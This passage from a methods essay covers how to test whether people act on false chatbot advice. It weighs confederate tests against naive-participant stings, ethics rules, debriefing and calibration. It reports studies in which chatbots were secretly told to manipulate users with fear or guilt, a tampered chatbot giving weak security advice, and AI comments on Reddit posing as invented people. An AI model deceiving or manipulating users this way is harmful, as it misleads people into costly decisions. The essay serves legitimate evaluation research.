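| | Yes | 46% | 81% | 35 points |
| Study 3, advice on request, with reminders of the stakes | No | 40% | 87% | 47 points |
| | Yes | 32% | 76% | 44 points |
| Study 4, advice shown automatically | No | 38% | 92% | 54 points |
| | Yes | 34% | 79% | 45 points |

With money at stake, people who had access to the AI gave fewer wrong answers in all three experiments, by 8 to 13 points. In Study 3, they asked for its advice on 4.53 of the six questions on average, down from 5.27. In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically, but their share of correct answers still rose from 7% to 14%, so they must have overridden the AI more often. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether they did so from memory or by looking the answer up.

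The last column, the closest measure here to net uptake, changed less consistently. It barely moved in Study 2, fell slightly in Study 3 and fell by 9 points in Study 4. Money also made people without the AI more careful, so part of the drop in the raw figure was unrelated to how people treated advice. Low stakes therefore probably inflate both the naive figure and net uptake, but net uptake by less. This is another reason to recruit a no-advice group and give it the same stakes.

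Ten cents a question is a small sum, although six correct answers would have earned more than the £0.30 participants received for taking part. The fund-fee experiment paid better, but less money depended on the choice itself. Based on its fees and average returns, picking the worse fund cost an investor at most about 9p on average, and about 6p if she had invested everything. She could easily have decided differently with £8,000 of savings at stake.

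Larger stakes may not always make people more cautious. In the AI Security Institute's trial, a language model rated how consequential and how hard to reverse each piece of advice was. People reported following high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice, and the rate stayed above 60%. But the researchers didn't assign the stakes at random, and someone who asks about changing career may already be close to leaving their job. The film experiments are better evidence of how stakes affect people, because they randomly assigned who had money to lose.

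### Participants who suspect something

A naive participant who suspects that the advice is false will usually be more careful than an ordinary user, which makes the naive participants' uptake figure too low. Researchers can't remove suspicion just by promising to be honest. Maier and colleagues told everyone that their donation study involved no deception, but only 64% of the people who had talked to a human adviser believed the adviser was human.

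Researchers often ask participants afterwards whether they suspected anything and exclude those who say yes. This can overcorrect. Suppose 60 of 100 naive savers overpay. Twenty of the 100 say they had doubts about the advice, and only five of those 20 overpaid. Excluding the 20 raises the figure from 60% to 69% (55 of 80). Some of the excluded savers may have been suspicious of the experiment, but others just noticed that the answer looked wrong. Noticing errors is one way real users protect themselves, so leaving those people out overstates uptake.

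The exclusion also biases the comparison with the baseline. Savers in the no-advice group never saw the false answer, so hardly any of them will report doubts about it. The testers would then compare the more trusting savers in one group with all the savers in the other. If the baseline is 12%, excluding the 20 savers raises net uptake from 48 points to 57.

What people say afterwards isn't fully reliable either. A saver who has just overpaid may claim that she saw through the deception all along, and if enough people do this, excluding them lowers the figure. Testers would do better to ask separately about the advice ("Did you think the answer might be wrong?") and about the study ("Did you think we might be misleading you?"). They should keep everyone in the main result and publish a second figure that excludes people who suspected the study. Maier and colleagues reran their main analyses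 with only the people who believed they had talked to a human, and donations still didn't differ.

It is safer to exclude people for something that happened before the advice. Greubel and colleagues tested participants' understanding of the instructions before the investment task and excluded anyone who got the same question wrong twice. The advice couldn't have affected those answers. But people who struggle with the instructions may also be the easiest to mislead about fees, so the remaining sample may be harder to fool than the public.

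### Participants who want to help

The demand characteristics that Orne described can lead participants to follow advice because they think they are supposed to, which makes the naive participants' uptake figure too high. In the tampered-chatbot experiment, the password task told people to create a password "based on the advice of the AI chatbot", and the antivirus task had similar wording. The participants also thought they were testing the chatbot, and it is hard to test a chatbot without following its advice. Someone could have entered a four-character password while knowing it was weak, as the paper's title suggests.

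Subtracting a no-advice baseline doesn't remove the effect of politeness, because people who get no advice have none to follow out of politeness. Comparing wrong advice with correct advice doesn't remove it either, because polite participants choose whichever fund they are advised to choose, which widens the difference between the groups.

Testers can reduce the problem by giving people a task that does not hint that they should follow the chatbot's answer, such as "Set up this computer so that it is safe to use for work". The instructions can also say that using the chatbot is optional. Paying people for a good result helps too, because it gives them a reason to choose the right answer over the one that seems expected. This may partly explain why people took more care in the film experiments when money was at stake.

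### Who takes part, and for how long

Most of these experiments recruited people through Prolific, a website where members complete studies for money. Its members are used to computers, and many have used chatbots. In the AI Security Institute's trial, younger people and more experienced chatbot users were more likely to say they had followed the advice, so a panel with too many of either group would overstate uptake among the public. Someone who earns £0.30 for a short survey also has a reason to accept the first answer and move on.

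But panel members may have seen enough studies to expect a trick, which would make the figure too low. Researchers also usually give them a question instead of using their own. A saver who asks a chatbot a real question about her ISA has already decided that its answer is worth having, and may be more willing to act on it than someone who asks as part of a survey. These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured their net effect for false advice. The pension experiment handled part of the problem well by recruiting only people who already managed the kind of pension it asked about.

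Matching the panel to the population by age and sex, as the AI Security Institute roughly did, corrects for those characteristics but not for how much participants care about the question. If the testers want to know about savers who ask chatbots about ISAs, they should recruit people who have savings and are thinking about where to put them, even if that means a smaller sample.

A single session probably makes the uptake figure too high for decisions that people can usually postpone. The fund-fee experiment took a median of 14 minutes, and participants had to choose before it ended. At home, a saver might leave the payment until the weekend, mention it to her sister or see a warning on the provider's website. Some people who would pay in the laboratory would therefore never pay at home. The chance to delay matters much less for a decision that takes seconds, such as clicking a link or choosing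 a password.

A short session may also miss the trust that builds up over months of good answers, and so underestimate uptake. A person who has relied on the same adviser all year without noticing a mistake may check it less than someone who first used it ten minutes ago. Lit and colleagues allowed for this on a small scale by having their chatbot give good advice for three tasks before the bad advice began.

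Testers can separate these effects by following people for longer, but they need a way to find out what people did. The AI Security Institute kept about 95% of its participants for the second session and still had to rely on their own accounts. With participants' permission, testers could ask for a bank or provider record showing whether a payment went through. If the guidance is false, however, waiting three weeks to see who overpays would leave people misled for that time.

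## How are naive participants protected, and how does protection change the result?

Protecting a naive saver can change the advice she gets, the decision she faces and who takes part in the test. Any of these changes can raise or lower the measured share of savers who act on the advice.

### What the rules ask

Research that the US government conducts or funds generally has to follow the Common Rule (*Protection of Human Subjects*, 2017). Researchers must normally explain a study's purpose before anyone agrees to take part. An ethics board can let them leave out some of the explanation if the study poses no more than minimal risk, could not practicably be done otherwise, and does not harm participants' rights or welfare. Whenever appropriate, researchers must supply the missing information afterwards.

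Minimal risk means the likely harm is no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations. A chatbot's wrong answer about ISAs arguably qualifies, since people get wrong answers every day. But a review board would probably refuse to let testers stand by while a saver paid in a real £8,000, and would object much less to a mock account.

Some brief, harmless experiments on adults, including those in which people divide a nominal amount of cash, are exempt from most of these requirements. If the researchers deceive participants about the nature or purpose of such an experiment, it is exempt only if the participants agreed in advance to be uninformed or misled about this.

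The American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017) also allows psychologists to deceive participants only if the study's likely value justifies it and no effective alternative is feasible. They may not deceive participants in research they expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as they can and let participants withdraw their data.

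The right to withdraw data can bias an uptake figure. Suppose 60 of 100 savers overpay, and ten of them later withdraw their data out of embarrassment. If nobody else withdraws, the figure falls from 60% to 56% (50 of 90). Testers should at least publish the number of withdrawals.

Whether a sting counts as deception depends partly on where the false answer comes from. Hertwig and Ortmann's *Deception in Experiments* found wide agreement that giving participants false information is deception, while withholding a study's hypotheses is not. Testers who instruct an adviser to state a false ISA limit are clearly deceiving the saver. If the adviser makes the mistake by itself and the testers keep quiet, they have told no lie. But the saver probably assumes that researchers would not let her rely on an answer they know is wrong. There is less agreement about whether breaking that assumption is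 deception, but she needs the same protection in either case.

### Economists and psychologists disagree

Experimental economists have a strong norm against deception, and some of their journals refuse studies that use it. They worry mainly that people who have been deceived once will stop believing instructions, which would spoil other researchers' experiments as well. Kelman had the same worry about psychology when he proposed role-playing as an alternative to deception.

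Psychologists have been more willing to deceive people and debrief them afterward. According to Hertwig and Ortmann, 73% of the articles in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* involved deception in 1978, and at least a third still did in the 1990s. Defenders of deception argued that participants rarely resent it and that suspicion has a negligible effect on results.

Hertwig and Ortmann checked both claims against published studies. The evidence on resentment was mixed. On suspicion, they found 14 conformity studies that compared participants who suspected deception with those who didn't. Suspicious participants conformed less in ten, and there was no significant difference in the other four. This doesn't prove that suspicion caused the difference, because people who distrust researchers may also be less inclined to follow a group.

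Experiments in which researchers created the suspicion themselves avoid that problem. Specific tip-offs about the deception tended to change participants' behavior, while a general warning that some studies involve deception usually did not.

Suspicion can also affect how people respond to a real event. Hertwig and Ortmann describe a mock jury study in which one of six jurors had a genuine epileptic seizure. Three of the other five later said they had wondered whether it was staged, and two looked for hidden observers while helping. The only one who helped promptly had never taken a psychology course.

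In *To Deceive or Not to Deceive* (2008), Jamison, Karlan and Schechter tested the economists' worry by deceiving some participants, telling them so, and inviting them to a later study. Deception changed who came back and, to a lesser extent, how they behaved in the later study. The two effects are hard to separate because those who returned may have been different from the start.

A 2018 survey suggested that the two professions are closer than their rules imply. Most of the 788 experimental economists who replied thought it important to avoid deception, but in several borderline cases about half would mostly accept it if there was no other good way to answer the question. Among 445 people who had taken part in experiments as students, 75% said they would return as often or more often after being deceived. The 2008 experiment is better evidence, however, because it recorded who actually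 returned rather than stated intentions.

In a sting, the economists' argument against deception matters most when testers keep using the same panel. People who dislike deception will gradually leave, and those who stay will learn to look for the trick. Recruiting savers for a single test does less of this damage but costs more.

### Google DeepMind's invented funds

Google DeepMind used many of the usual protections in nine experiments on finance, health and public policy, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). In each experiment, about a third of the participants read cards that favoured one option. The others talked to a chatbot, Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had secretly told to promote one option.

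The researchers gave the chatbot the same kind of hidden goal in two sets of instructions. In one, they told it to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other, they told it not to deceive participants or invent misinformation.

In the finance experiment, participants thought they were trying out an investment platform. They divided an imaginary £1,000 between two invented funds, one steady and one risky, then divided it again after the conversation. The researchers locked this second choice and offered a £1 bonus, which participants could keep or stake on their chosen mix. The researchers told them that a replay of past market data would double the stake, leave it unchanged or halve it, but there was no replay.

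The health experiment offered two invented supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation. Participants could give up some or all of a bonus for a trial lasting three to seven days. In the policy experiment, they could sign a petition and give up some or all of a £3 bonus to a non-profit campaigning for their side. The non-profits were also invented, and the researchers barred participants from leaving the browser window so they couldn't look up the organisations. Every experiment ended with a video and a written explanation of the deception, followed by a compulsory quiz to check that participants had understood.

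The table compares people who read the cards with people whose chatbot had instructions to manipulate them. The percentages come from the published counts, combined across the three countries. "Changed sides" covers only people who at first leaned against the option that the cards or chatbot promoted.

| Subject | Changed sides: cards | Changed sides: chatbot | Committed money: cards | Committed money: chatbot |
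|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 35% | 65% | 52% | 62% |
| Public policy | 31% | 49% | 12% | 15% |
| Health | 46% | 55% | 10% | 11% |

The chatbot changed more minds than the cards in all three subjects, but spending clearly rose only in finance. In public policy, the margin of error puts the difference in donations between roughly zero and 5 percentage points, so a small effect is possible. A tester who had measured only beliefs would have expected a much larger effect.

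The design of the bonus may explain some of this. A coin toss that either doubles or halves £1 pays £1.25 on average, so staking the money looked like a good bet, and half of the people who read the cards took it. Donating, by contrast, only lost the giver money. People also staked the bonus on whichever mix they had chosen, so someone who rejected the chatbot's advice and bet on her own choice seems to count as having committed money too.

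The 62% figure doesn't measure how often participants followed false guidance, because neither fund was the wrong answer. The comparison group had read one-sided cards, so it doesn't provide a no-advice baseline either.

Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments involved no real-world harm, and say that causing it to participants would be indefensible. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's summary of the work, King (2026) adds that people's behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict what they do elsewhere. The company is looking for ethical ways to run tests with higher stakes.

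Protection also limited what the chatbot could say. The researchers ran extra conversations with simulated users, partly because they could push the chatbot to be more adversarial when no real person would see its replies. When instructed to manipulate in the policy conversations, the chatbot used a manipulative tactic in 64.5% of its replies to simulated users and 30.3% of its replies to people. Akbulut and colleagues think the difference probably arose because simulated users converse differently. Whatever the cause, a test that is gentle enough for volunteers may not show how people would respond to a malicious adviser.

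### What each safeguard does to the figure

Using an invented product protects participants after the test as well as during it. If the false guidance concerns a made-up "Harbour Account", a saver who remembers it next year can't lose money by acting on it. But she also has no experience of Harbour Accounts and nowhere to check the rules, whereas a saver with a real ISA could look up the allowance in a minute. If the testers lock the browser, she can't even search and find that there is no information. Invented products therefore probably make people follow false guidance more often than they would with real products, unless the testers also write a realistic help page that gives the correct rule.

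Testers can cap losses by providing the money themselves or promising to refund any mistake. This protects the saver's £8,000 but may make her careless, since people in the film-question experiments took more care when they had money to lose. A cap is least likely to affect her decision if the testers set it high enough to matter and use the same one in the no-advice group. Refunding losses without telling her in advance would preserve her caution but briefly expose her to a loss she hadn't agreed to.

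A third option is for the testers to give the saver a realistic payment page and intercept the payment before any money moves. She is then deciding about her own savings, so this comes closest to real uptake. The result depends on when the testers intercept the payment. Suppose 60 of 100 savers press "pay", and the provider then asks whether they have paid into another ISA this year. If 15 of them would back out when asked, intercepting at the first click gives 60% and intercepting after the question gives 45%. The second figure is closer to what would happen with that provider.

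Filters like the one in the UK AI Security Institute's trial replace harmful messages before the participant reads them. In a sting, a filter can remove the advice that the testers want to study. Suppose an adviser gives 40 of 100 savers a false ISA limit, and 24 of those 40 would overpay because of it. A filter that replaces 30 of the 40 answers leaves ten savers with the false limit, of whom perhaps six overpay. Uptake caused by the false advice then falls from 24% to 6%, although neither the adviser nor the savers are any more careful.

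Dividing six by ten recovers the original 60% rate among savers who saw false advice only if the filter removes answers at random. A filter is more likely to catch blatant errors and miss subtle ones, and subtle errors may be more believable. Testers who need a filter should keep the blocked messages and publish how many there were. They could also set the filter to block dangerous advice on other subjects while letting through the false statement the ethics board approved.

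The adviser's own safeguards may also change the result. In Google DeepMind's health experiment, participants rated the chatbot as more repetitive and less knowledgeable than in the other two subject areas. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its built-in health guardrails may have made it less engaging. They also found that the health cards were unusually persuasive, which would make the chatbot's additional effect look smaller. A test should include built-in guardrails if customers get them too, but a filter added by the testers makes the adviser different from the product customers use.

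Warnings give people a fair chance to protect themselves. A general warning that the chatbot can make mistakes probably won't change much. General warnings had weak effects in Hertwig and Ortmann's review, although those were about researchers, not advisers. A specific warning, such as "Check the ISA limit before you pay", would protect the saver much better but largely defeat the purpose of the test. If the real product carries a warning, the testers should reproduce it word for word.

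Advance consent lets people decide whether they are willing to be misled. Prolific's *What are deception studies?* explains that researchers using the recruitment site may run deception studies only with members who have said they are comfortable with them. Members can't tell beforehand which studies involve deception, but they can read in the same guidance that a promised bonus may not be real. A participant who remembers this has less reason to worry about losing the bonus, which could make her more willing to follow bad advice. She may also be more alert to tricks, which would make her less willing to follow it. Recruiting the no-advice group from the same pool keeps the comparison fair, but doesn't make either group typical of savers.

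The Common Rule requires additional safeguards for people who are vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, including those with impaired decision-making and those who are economically or educationally disadvantaged. It doesn't require researchers to exclude them, but many testers will because it is simpler. Suppose 20 of 100 savers are vulnerable, and 15 of them would overpay, compared with 40 of the other 80. Excluding the vulnerable savers lowers the share who overpay from 55% to 50%. More importantly, testers then learn nothing about the people whom false advice may harm most. Testers could include them in a version with an invented account and someone on hand to help.

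Testers can use stopping rules to halt a test if, for example, participants become distressed or too many of them overpay. A rule based on overpayments can exaggerate uptake. Suppose the true rate is 50%, and the testers stop if at least 14 of the first 20 savers overpay. That will happen by chance in about 6% of such tests, and the measured uptake in those tests will be at least 70%. If the testers set the rule in advance, they can allow for this in the analysis. Stopping individual conversations causes a different problem, since the savers who become upset may be those who took the advice most seriously. The testers should report these savers separately rather than dropping them from the total.

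### Can debriefing undo a false belief?

The American Psychological Association's 1982 principles, which Athabasca University's *Principle H* reproduces, told researchers to explain the study afterwards and try to remove any misconceptions. In the ISA case, the testers have to tell the saver the real limit and how much more she can pay into her ISA this tax year, as well as telling her that the chatbot was part of an experiment.

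Even a clear correction may not undo the effects of false feedback. In 1975, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them false scores. The researchers then explained that the scores had nothing to do with performance. People who had been told they did well still tended to rate their own ability at the task higher than people who had been told they did badly rated theirs.

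One explanation is that people find their own reasons to believe what they first hear, and keep those reasons after learning that it was false. A saver might decide that separate limits make sense because separate companies run the accounts, and still find that convincing after hearing that the chatbot was wrong. Ross and colleagues also tried a fuller debriefing that explained how false impressions can persist, and it generally removed people's mistaken beliefs about themselves.

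Later work is more encouraging and suggests that a careful debriefing can work. In 2007, Cathy McFarland and colleagues found that people gave up their false beliefs more readily if researchers told them that the test itself was bogus, as well as their score. In 2020, Gillian Murphy and colleagues reported on people who were debriefed after reading invented news stories in an earlier study. Six months later, false memories of those stories had fallen considerably. These studies concerned test scores and news stories, so testers can't assume that debriefing works as well for financial or medical advice.

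A compulsory quiz like Google DeepMind's shows that people understood the explanation when they heard it. To find out whether the correction lasts, testers could wait a week, then ask savers how much they may pay in and compare their answers with those of people who never saw the false answer. If 90% of the people who never saw it answer correctly but only 75% of the savers do, the test has left some savers misinformed despite the debriefing.

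The timing of the debriefing can also affect the measured uptake of false guidance. Participants who learn the truth immediately may tell others who haven't yet taken part, and those people may not admit to knowing. In an experiment with 624 psychology students, a confederate told half of them beforehand that the feedback they would get was false. When researchers later asked about prior information, the informed students had an average admission score of 1.21 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.10 for the others. After a full debriefing, the informed students' average rose only to 1.62.

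Testers could prevent such leaks by debriefing everybody at the end. A delay of a few days does little harm if the account is invented, but if the test uses real ISA rules, a saver could overpay in the meantime. In that case, the testers should correct her immediately and recruit people who are unlikely to know one another.

### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran a test on Reddit users without their consent. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used AI to write more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The accounts did not reveal that an AI had written the comments, and some posed as invented people, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, the researchers also had an AI guess the user's age, political views and other personal details from earlier posts.

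The forum's moderators learned about the experiment only after it had ended, and they told members about it in April 2025. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, which banned undisclosed AI comments. After the moderators and many users objected, the researchers decided not to publish their results.

A draft had reported that the AI comments were three to six times as likely as human ones to win a "delta", the mark that users award when a comment changes their view. The setting was realistic because users were discussing opinions they had chosen to post, and nothing suggested to them that they were in an experiment. This removes several of the biases that consent and invented products introduce.

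The researchers still had no way to see whether anyone acted on a changed view, because a delta is only a public statement that the view has changed. Some of the accounts that replied might also have been bots. Because the researchers hid the experiment, they couldn't ask users what they had suspected, screen out people who might be distressed by a story about rape, or correct the false stories soon afterwards.

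Secret tests can also make a setting less trustworthy for everyone else who uses it. Members of the forum now have good reason to doubt that a moving personal story comes from a person. The economists' argument about shared trust applies to a public website too.

### Giving another participant the motive to mislead

Researchers can study deception without lying themselves if they let one participant profit from misleading another. Alberti and Güth did this in *Studying deception without deceiving participants* (2012) with groups of three students in Jena, Germany. One student played the experimenter, one had either €8 or €24 to share, and the third was to receive whatever the second gave away.

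The student playing the experimenter could secretly leave out the recipient, saving the recipient's €5 attendance fee and keeping the money that the second student thought he was giving away. She did so in 46 of 51 groups. The researchers then revealed that she had been able to do this, and had the other two play again with no possibility of exclusion. Their choices didn't change significantly, and didn't differ significantly from those in 50 groups where exclusion had never been possible. With about 50 groups in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest change.

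The researchers paid the excluded recipients their €5 themselves. The design also relied on withholding information about the trick and the second round until each had happened. Alberti and Güth compare delegating deception to using a subcontractor who pays unfair wages, and argue that a ban on deception should apply to everyone involved. Testers who pay someone to mislead a saver are still partly responsible for the result.

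In a version for AI advisers, one participant could play an account provider and earn a bonus whenever a saver pays in more than the limit. The provider would choose whether the adviser gives the correct limit or a false one. The testers could then truthfully tell savers that another participant controls the adviser and may profit from their decision. In the fund-fee experiment, a similar notice about another participant's bonus hardly changed how many investors chose the worse fund, so telling savers this might not greatly reduce how many follow the false guidance.

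This design is best suited to studying advisers that someone has deliberately corrupted. It is less useful for studying ordinary mistakes, because nobody profits when a chatbot gets the ISA rules wrong by accident. It also reduces experimental control, since the participants who choose to lie decide which savers receive false advice. The testers could restore random assignment by having each provider choose instructions for two savers, then carrying out the choice for one saver picked at random and giving the other the correct limit. They would still have to cap the savers' losses and correct the false limit afterwards.

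## Can one figure be calibrated against the other?

Testers can repeat confederate conversations cheaply and safely, while every naive participant costs money and needs protection. They could save a lot by running both tests once, working out how the two figures relate, and converting each new confederate figure into an estimate of what real savers would do. How well this works depends on why the figures differ. A new adviser can change either the conversation gap or the response gap without changing the other.

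### Splitting the difference

The testers first sort the adviser's replies into types, such as confident false advice, hedged false advice and everything else. For each type $a$, they need four numbers:

- $p_C(a)$, the share of confederate conversations that contain it
- $p_N(a)$, the share of naive participants' conversations that contain it
- $r(a)$, which is 1 if the scripted rule counts that advice as grounds for acting and 0 if it doesn't
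- $q(a)$, the share of naive participants who take the wrong action after receiving it

The confederate figure $U_C$ and the naive figure $U_N$ are then

$$U_C=\sum_a p_C(a)\,r(a),\qquad U_N=\sum_a p_N(a)\,q(a),$$

and the difference between them splits into two parts:

$$U_C-U_N=\underbrace{\sum_a \big(p_C(a)-p_N(a)\big)\,r(a)}_{\text{conversation gap}}+\underbrace{\sum_a p_N(a)\,\big(r(a)-q(a)\big)}_{\text{response gap}}.$$

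The conversation gap is how much the rule's total changes when the testers apply it to naive participants' conversations instead of the confederates'. The response gap is the difference between the rule's results and the naive participants' real decisions in their own conversations.

The table below extends the invented ISA example. Confederates get the same mix of advice as before, and the rule counts only unhedged false advice.

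| Type of advice | Confederates who got it ($p_C$) | Rule ($r$) | Naive savers who got it ($p_N$) | Of those savers, share who overpaid ($q$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident false | 50% | 1 | 35% | 60% |
| Hedged false | 30% | 0 | 40% | 30% |
| Other | 20% | 0 | 25% | 8% |

The confederate figure is 50%, and the naive figure is 0.35 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.08 = 35%. The conversation gap is 15 percentage points, because confederates got confident false advice that much more often than naive savers did. This gap accounts for the whole difference between the two figures, and the response gap is 0.14 − 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.

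This rule has a response gap of zero, but it is wrong about every type of advice. Out of 100 naive savers, it wrongly counts 14 as having overpaid when they ignored confident false advice, and it misses 14 who overpaid after hedged or other advice. It misclassifies 28 savers in 100, and its total is right only because the two kinds of mistake are equally common. A gap of zero could therefore easily mislead testers into thinking their rule predicts people well.

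The split also depends on which weights the testers choose. If they instead weight the conversation gap by $q$ and the response gap by $p_C$, the two parts are 5.6 and 9.4 points, which still total 15. The 5.6 points are then how much more often real savers would overpay if they got the confederates' advice. Both splits are valid but answer slightly different questions, so testers should choose one before they see the data, or publish both.

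These formulas give the naive figure, not net uptake. Net uptake is the naive figure minus the baseline, which tests with confederates cannot measure. With the 12% baseline from the earlier example, net uptake is 35 − 12 = 23 points.

### Trying the conversion on another adviser

Suppose the testers have all these numbers for one adviser, Adviser A, and want to estimate uptake for Adviser B from confederate conversations alone. Adviser B hedges more, giving confederates confident false advice in 20% of conversations, hedged false advice in 60% and other advice in 20%. The testers could estimate uptake in at least four ways.

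| Method | Estimate for Adviser B |
|---|---|
| Use the confederate figure unchanged | 20% |
| Subtract the 15-point difference found for Adviser A | 5% |
| Multiply by Adviser A's ratio, 0.35 ÷ 0.50 | 14% |
| Weight each type of advice by $q$ | 31.6% |

The last estimate is 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.08 = 0.316. If Adviser B's users respond to each type of advice as Adviser A's did, both simple corrections, subtracting and multiplying, lower a figure that was already too low. It was too low because the rule scores hedged advice as zero and Adviser B gives a lot of it.

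The 31.6% estimate still contains a conversation gap. For Adviser A, the same weighting of the confederates' transcripts gives 40.6%, but only 35% of naive savers overpaid. The testers can correct this by having uninformed people ask Adviser B the question and grading its replies. If those people got the three types of advice in 15%, 60% and 25% of conversations, the estimate would fall to 29%.

The calibration also assumes that savers are equally likely to act on a given type of advice from either adviser. Adviser A may hedge by adding "but check with HMRC", while Adviser B says "I'm really not sure about this". If only 10% of savers act on Adviser B's hedged advice, the estimate for its confederate transcripts drops from 31.6% to 19.6%. Narrower types would reduce this problem but leave fewer savers in each type for estimating $q$.

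### Crossing the transcripts with the decisions

The testers can measure both gaps for Adviser A by applying each test's method of deciding whether to act to the other test's transcripts. They apply the scripted rule to the naive participants' transcripts, which takes only some extra grading. They also recruit new naive participants to read the confederates' transcripts and decide what to do, with the same mock account and debriefing as the original participants. If people respond to a transcript as they would to their own conversation, the four results in the invented example would be as follows.

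| Whose conversations? | The scripted rule decides | Naive people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Confederates' | 50% | 40.6% |
| Naive participants' | 35% | 35% |

The conversation gap, shown in the columns, is 15 points under the rule and 5.6 points when people decide. The response gap, shown in the rows, is 9.4 points for the confederates' conversations and zero for the naive participants'. A tester who had only the top-left and bottom-right cells would know that the figures differ by 15 points but not why.

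Reading a conversation is a weaker experience than having one. A saver who reads someone else's chat can't ask about her own circumstances, and may not care much about a stranger's question. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults either discussed a political issue with an AI or read a 200-word persuasive message it had written. Conversation changed opinions more than the message did, by 2.94 percentage points (41% more) with GPT-4o and 3.60 points (52% more) with GPT-4.5.

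Those conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so people probably saw more arguments and could also reply. A transcript would preserve the extra arguments and lose only the chance to reply, so the loss from reading one may be smaller. But a chatbot can adapt to the person it is talking to, and someone reading a transcript would see replies adapted to another person. In *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (2025), which compared fixed text with chatbots for encouraging environmentally friendly behaviour, the personalised chatbot asked follow-up questions and adjusted its replies to the answers.

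To measure how much uptake falls when people read a conversation instead of having it, testers can recruit another group to read the naive participants' transcripts. If 28% of these readers pay in the £8,000, compared with 35% of the people who had the conversations, then reading lowered uptake by about 7 percentage points. To find the conversation gap, the testers should compare the people who read confederates' transcripts with the people who read naive participants' transcripts, since both groups only read.

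### Who gets the confident advice

Even with a large sample, $q$ may not measure the effect of the advice. An adviser that tends to agree with users will give more confident false advice to savers who ask leading questions. Many of those savers already believe the false rule, so their overpayments are partly due to that prior belief.

In the example, 35 of every 100 naive savers got confident false advice, and 21 of them overpaid. Suppose 15 of the 35 had asked, "Each ISA has its own limit, doesn't it?", and 13 of these overpaid. The other 20 asked a neutral question, and 8 of them overpaid. The overall rate is 60%, but it is 87% for savers who asked the leading question and 40% for those who asked a neutral one. If the adviser had given confident false advice to all 100 savers, and the remaining 65 had responded like the 20 who asked neutral questions, 47 of the 100 would have overpaid,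 fewer than the 60 expected from the overall rate.

The testers can deal with this problem by randomly choosing whether to instruct the adviser to give each saver confident false, hedged false or correct advice, much as Greubel and colleagues randomly chose which fund their chatbot promoted. Savers who already believe the false rule would then be about equally common in all three groups, so differences in overpayment would come from the advice. Giving the transcripts to readers at random has a similar advantage, although a transcript that contains confident advice also tends to contain a leading question.

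Testers don't always need the randomised rate. If Adviser A normally gives its false answer to people who ask leading questions, 60% is the right rate for its own users, and 47% is closer to right for an adviser that makes the same mistake whatever the question. Testers who want to convert between advisers should ask savers about the rule before the conversation, and calculate $q$ separately for those who already have it wrong. Asking may prompt some savers to look up the rule, so testers should mix the question in with several others.

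Random assignment also has drawbacks. Testers must deceive savers outright, and errors the adviser is instructed to make may be more uniform and better argued than those it makes by accident.

### How many savers it takes

With 200 naive participants, a naive figure of 35% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The individual values of $q$ are less certain because each comes from only some of the 200. The margin would be about 11 points for the 60% rate among the roughly 70 savers who get confident false advice, and about 10 points for the 30% rate among the 80 who get hedged false advice.

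To narrow the margin of error on the 60% rate to 5 percentage points, the testers would need about 370 savers who received confident false advice. Adviser A gives such advice to 35% of naive savers, so the testers would have to recruit more than 1,050 people. Random assignment also helps, because it lets the testers decide how many savers get each type of advice.

The gaps are hard to measure for the same reason. With 100 confederate conversations and 200 naive ones, the 15-point conversation gap has a margin of about 12 points, so it could be from 3 to 27 points. The response gap is zero, with a margin of about 7 points. Testers therefore couldn't honestly claim that their rule matches the public exactly, even on average.

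Converting Adviser B's figure is more promising. With 100 confederate conversations and the values of $q$ from Adviser A's 200 savers, the 31.6% has a margin of error of about 7 points, roughly what the testers would get by recruiting 200 new savers for Adviser B. They could reuse the same values for advisers C and D, but a mistake in $q$ would then affect every estimate. The margin also doesn't account for any difference between how savers respond to Adviser A and to Adviser B, which could be larger than the margin itself.

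### What economists learned about correction factors

Economists have worked on a similar conversion for decades. They often use surveys to ask people how much they would pay for something without a market price, such as a cleaner river. People usually name more than they pay when the money is real, a difference economists call hypothetical bias. Survey respondents know that the payment isn't real, but they differ from confederates because nobody has told them a secret answer. Research on this bias shows how well a correction factor can work when one group makes real decisions and the other doesn't.

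List and Gallet (2001) combined 29 experimental studies in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?* and found that, on average, people in hypothetical situations overstated their preferences by a factor of about three. Dividing every survey answer by three would correct only for the average overstatement. A panel advising the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had earlier suggested dividing by two.

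The ratio of hypothetical to actual value varied widely around its average, from 0.76 to 25.08, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*. Murphy, Allen and colleagues included only studies that had asked for hypothetical and real payments in the same way, for a total of 83 comparisons from 28 studies. The mean ratio was 2.60, but the median was 1.35. Ten comparisons with very large ratios, averaging 10.3, raised the mean, while the other 73 averaged 1.54.

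Suppose a survey finds that people would pay $100 for something. Dividing by the median ratio gives $74, and dividing by the mean gives $38. The smallest ratio gives $132, and the largest gives $4. Choosing between these estimates would require knowing which of the 83 comparisons the new case most resembles.

Murphy and colleagues looked for what makes the ratio large and found that the best predictor was the size of the hypothetical payment. They reported predictions of almost no overstatement for a stated value of $10, a ratio of 1.5 at $21.50 and a ratio of 2 at $32.50, although their simplest model gave a ratio of 1.84 at only $7.18. The right correction factor therefore depends on both the amount and the choice of model. Other characteristics, such as whether the product was private or public, mattered in some versions of the analysis but not in others, which they attributed partly to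 the lack of any theory of why the bias arises.

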